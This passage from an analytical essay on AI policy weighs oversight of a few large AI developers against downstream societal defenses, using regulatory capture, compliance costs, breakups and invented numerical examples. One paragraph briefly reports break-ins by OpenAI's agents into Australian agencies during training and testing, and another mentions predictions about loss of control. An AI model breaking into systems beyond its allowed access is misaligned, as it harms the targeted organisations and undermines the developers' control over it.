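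They also think relying on control over a few developers is risky. If one developer's safeguards fail or someone leaks its model, a country that has neglected its other defenses will have little protection. Limiting who may build powerful AI would also make more products depend on the same few models, a danger they compare to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

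*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts downstream measures by when they take effect. For example, a weapons manufacturer guarding against email scams could hide its employees' contact details so that fewer scams reach them. It could limit how many employees can open secret files, so that a successful scam exposes less. It could also plant false documents among the real ones to make stolen files less useful. Bernardi and colleagues see these measures as a complement to oversight of developers, which gets harder as training becomes cheaper. The computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

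In the invented example, supporters of this view would choose a low rate for oversight of large developers and a high rate for effort elsewhere. Good security practice would have stopped most of the autumn cyberattacks that British officials saw, which partly supports their view. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI to help defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers could use them, and that hasn't clearly happened.

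Governments may prefer to regulate developers because it is easier rather than more effective. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, point out that a president can restrict an AI company alone, while better defenses require money from legislators and work by many agencies, hospitals and schools. This is a fair criticism of governments, but the same difficulty weakens the case for downstream measures. If a government is unlikely to carry out a security program for every hospital, it should expect less benefit from the program.

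### Where downstream defenses fall short

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little research so far on whether downstream measures work against AI, and notes that organizations tend to spend too little on protections that mostly benefit others. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, offered up to £4 million in total for projects to protect society, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The low spending could be a reason to spend more, because the first projects are often the most useful, but it doesn't show whether a particular project works.

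Speed is another problem. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users of AI determine how fast it spreads, and that AI developers are among the boldest. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, which would be too fast for hospitals and power companies to adapt. METR's finding that Anthropic's research has sped up fits the claim about developers but doesn't establish the prediction.

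Narayanan and Kapoor reply that catastrophic loss of control is speculative and that organizations test AI on small jobs before they trust it with important ones. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents are a counterexample, because they happened during training and testing, before any customer could decide how far to trust the model. However, better security at the Australian agencies might have kept the agent out.

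Regulating only the companies that build on AI models can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that turns it into a product. A simplified version of its analysis, again with invented numbers, shows how. Customers pay more for a safer product, so each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product. Adding safety costs each company the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1 and each company's profit is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

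Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 0.9. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to add all 0.9. It still makes a profit of 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, so it stays in business. The developer earns 0.9 at no cost, which is better than 0.75, so it stops spending on safety. The rule has lowered the product's safety from 1 to 0.9.

If the law instead requires a safety level of 0.6 from the developer and 1.2 from the finished product, each company adds 0.6 and makes a profit of 0.84. The product is safer and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. This result depends on customers paying for safety, which they are less likely to do when the victims are other people. Still, it is a good reason not to exempt the large developers when regulating everyone else.

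In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner offers a compromise based on an "adaptation buffer", the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to many others. Regulators can study the leading models to learn what attackers will soon be able to do, and use the delay to strengthen defenses. For hacking, the buffer is six to seven months, which is how far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones.

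Under this approach, overseeing the few largest developers makes spending on everyone else more effective, because hospitals and power companies learn what to prepare for. The invented example doesn't include this effect. Toner doesn't expect adaptation to prevent loss of control and thinks it may also fail against misuse if AI advances very quickly, so the leading developers would still need close supervision.

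### Capture, entrenchment and newcomers

Concentrating oversight on a few companies makes it easier for them to bend the regulator's decisions to their own interests, which is known as regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few firms have most of the resources. Officials who don't understand a model have to ask the people who built it. Anthropic's power to redact METR's findings is a mild example of the same dependence.

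*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) goes further and says that significant influence over policy by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can itself be viewed as regulatory capture. That seems too broad, since a regulator that refused to listen to developers would make worse rules. The test should be whether others, such as independent evaluators, unions or a second regulator, can check what the developers say.

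Capture makes oversight less effective, but that doesn't necessarily justify moving effort elsewhere. If capture halved the rate for large developers in the invented example from 10% to 5%, a regulator with 40 units should use about 30 on them, up from 23.5, because more of their harm would remain to be prevented. Fixing the capture would be better still. For a regulator with 20 units, it would reduce the remaining harm from 62 to 48.

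Rules can also entrench the companies they are meant to restrain. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but 2% for one that has just passed California's $500 million revenue threshold. Exempting small companies protects start-ups, but it gives them a reason to stay below the threshold. Requiring a license to build powerful models would probably entrench incumbents more than inspections would, because a newcomer without a license couldn't compete at all.

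Exemptions can also become outdated when a newcomer grows quickly. A company that triples in size every year can be three times as big as it was at its last annual review, and Meituan's model became popular within weeks. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that covering too many companies would distract regulators from the most dangerous systems, and that governments have few people with the necessary expertise.

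A regulator could give every new model a cheap standard test and then inspect only the developers whose models show dangerous abilities. In the invented example, moving 2 of the 20 units from the large developers to such tests would increase the harm from those developers by 1.8 units, so the tests would be worthwhile if they prevented more harm than that. The regulator couldn't undo the release of an open-weight model, but it could use the test results to warn organizations that attackers might target with the model.

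### Would breaking up the largest developers help?

A government could also try to break up the largest developers. For harms that add up, this would make the yearly total vary less without lowering its average. If OpenAI's 46% of assistant users were split equally between two companies, h would fall from 0.55 to 0.44. The standard deviation of total harm would then fall by 20% if companies' failures were independent, but by less than 2% if the correlation between any two companies were 0.75. Even the smaller reduction would take time, because both halves would run the same models at first.

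Breaking up a large developer could increase the risk of harms that need only one failure. In the earlier example of five developers with a 1% yearly risk each, splitting one in two would raise the total from 4.9% to 5.9% if each half still had a 1% risk. The total would stay at 4.9% if each half had half of the original risk. Each half might well have more than that, because both would have copies of the most capable models for thieves to steal, and each would have a new rival to race. Bernardi and colleagues add that more developers will make more varied decisions about safeguards, and that some will release models without any.

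The best argument for breaking up a developer is that it would reduce the concentration of power, a risk these calculations leave out. The experts in the Delphi study ranked that risk among the five most severe, with an 18% chance of catastrophe within five years if nothing changes. But they also ranked competition between developers among the five, at 17%, and a breakup would probably increase it.

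Separating cloud companies from developers might avoid some of this trade-off. If Google had to sell its data centers, the number of frontier developers would stay the same, and Anthropic would no longer rent chips from a direct competitor. But several developers would still depend on the new owner as a supplier.
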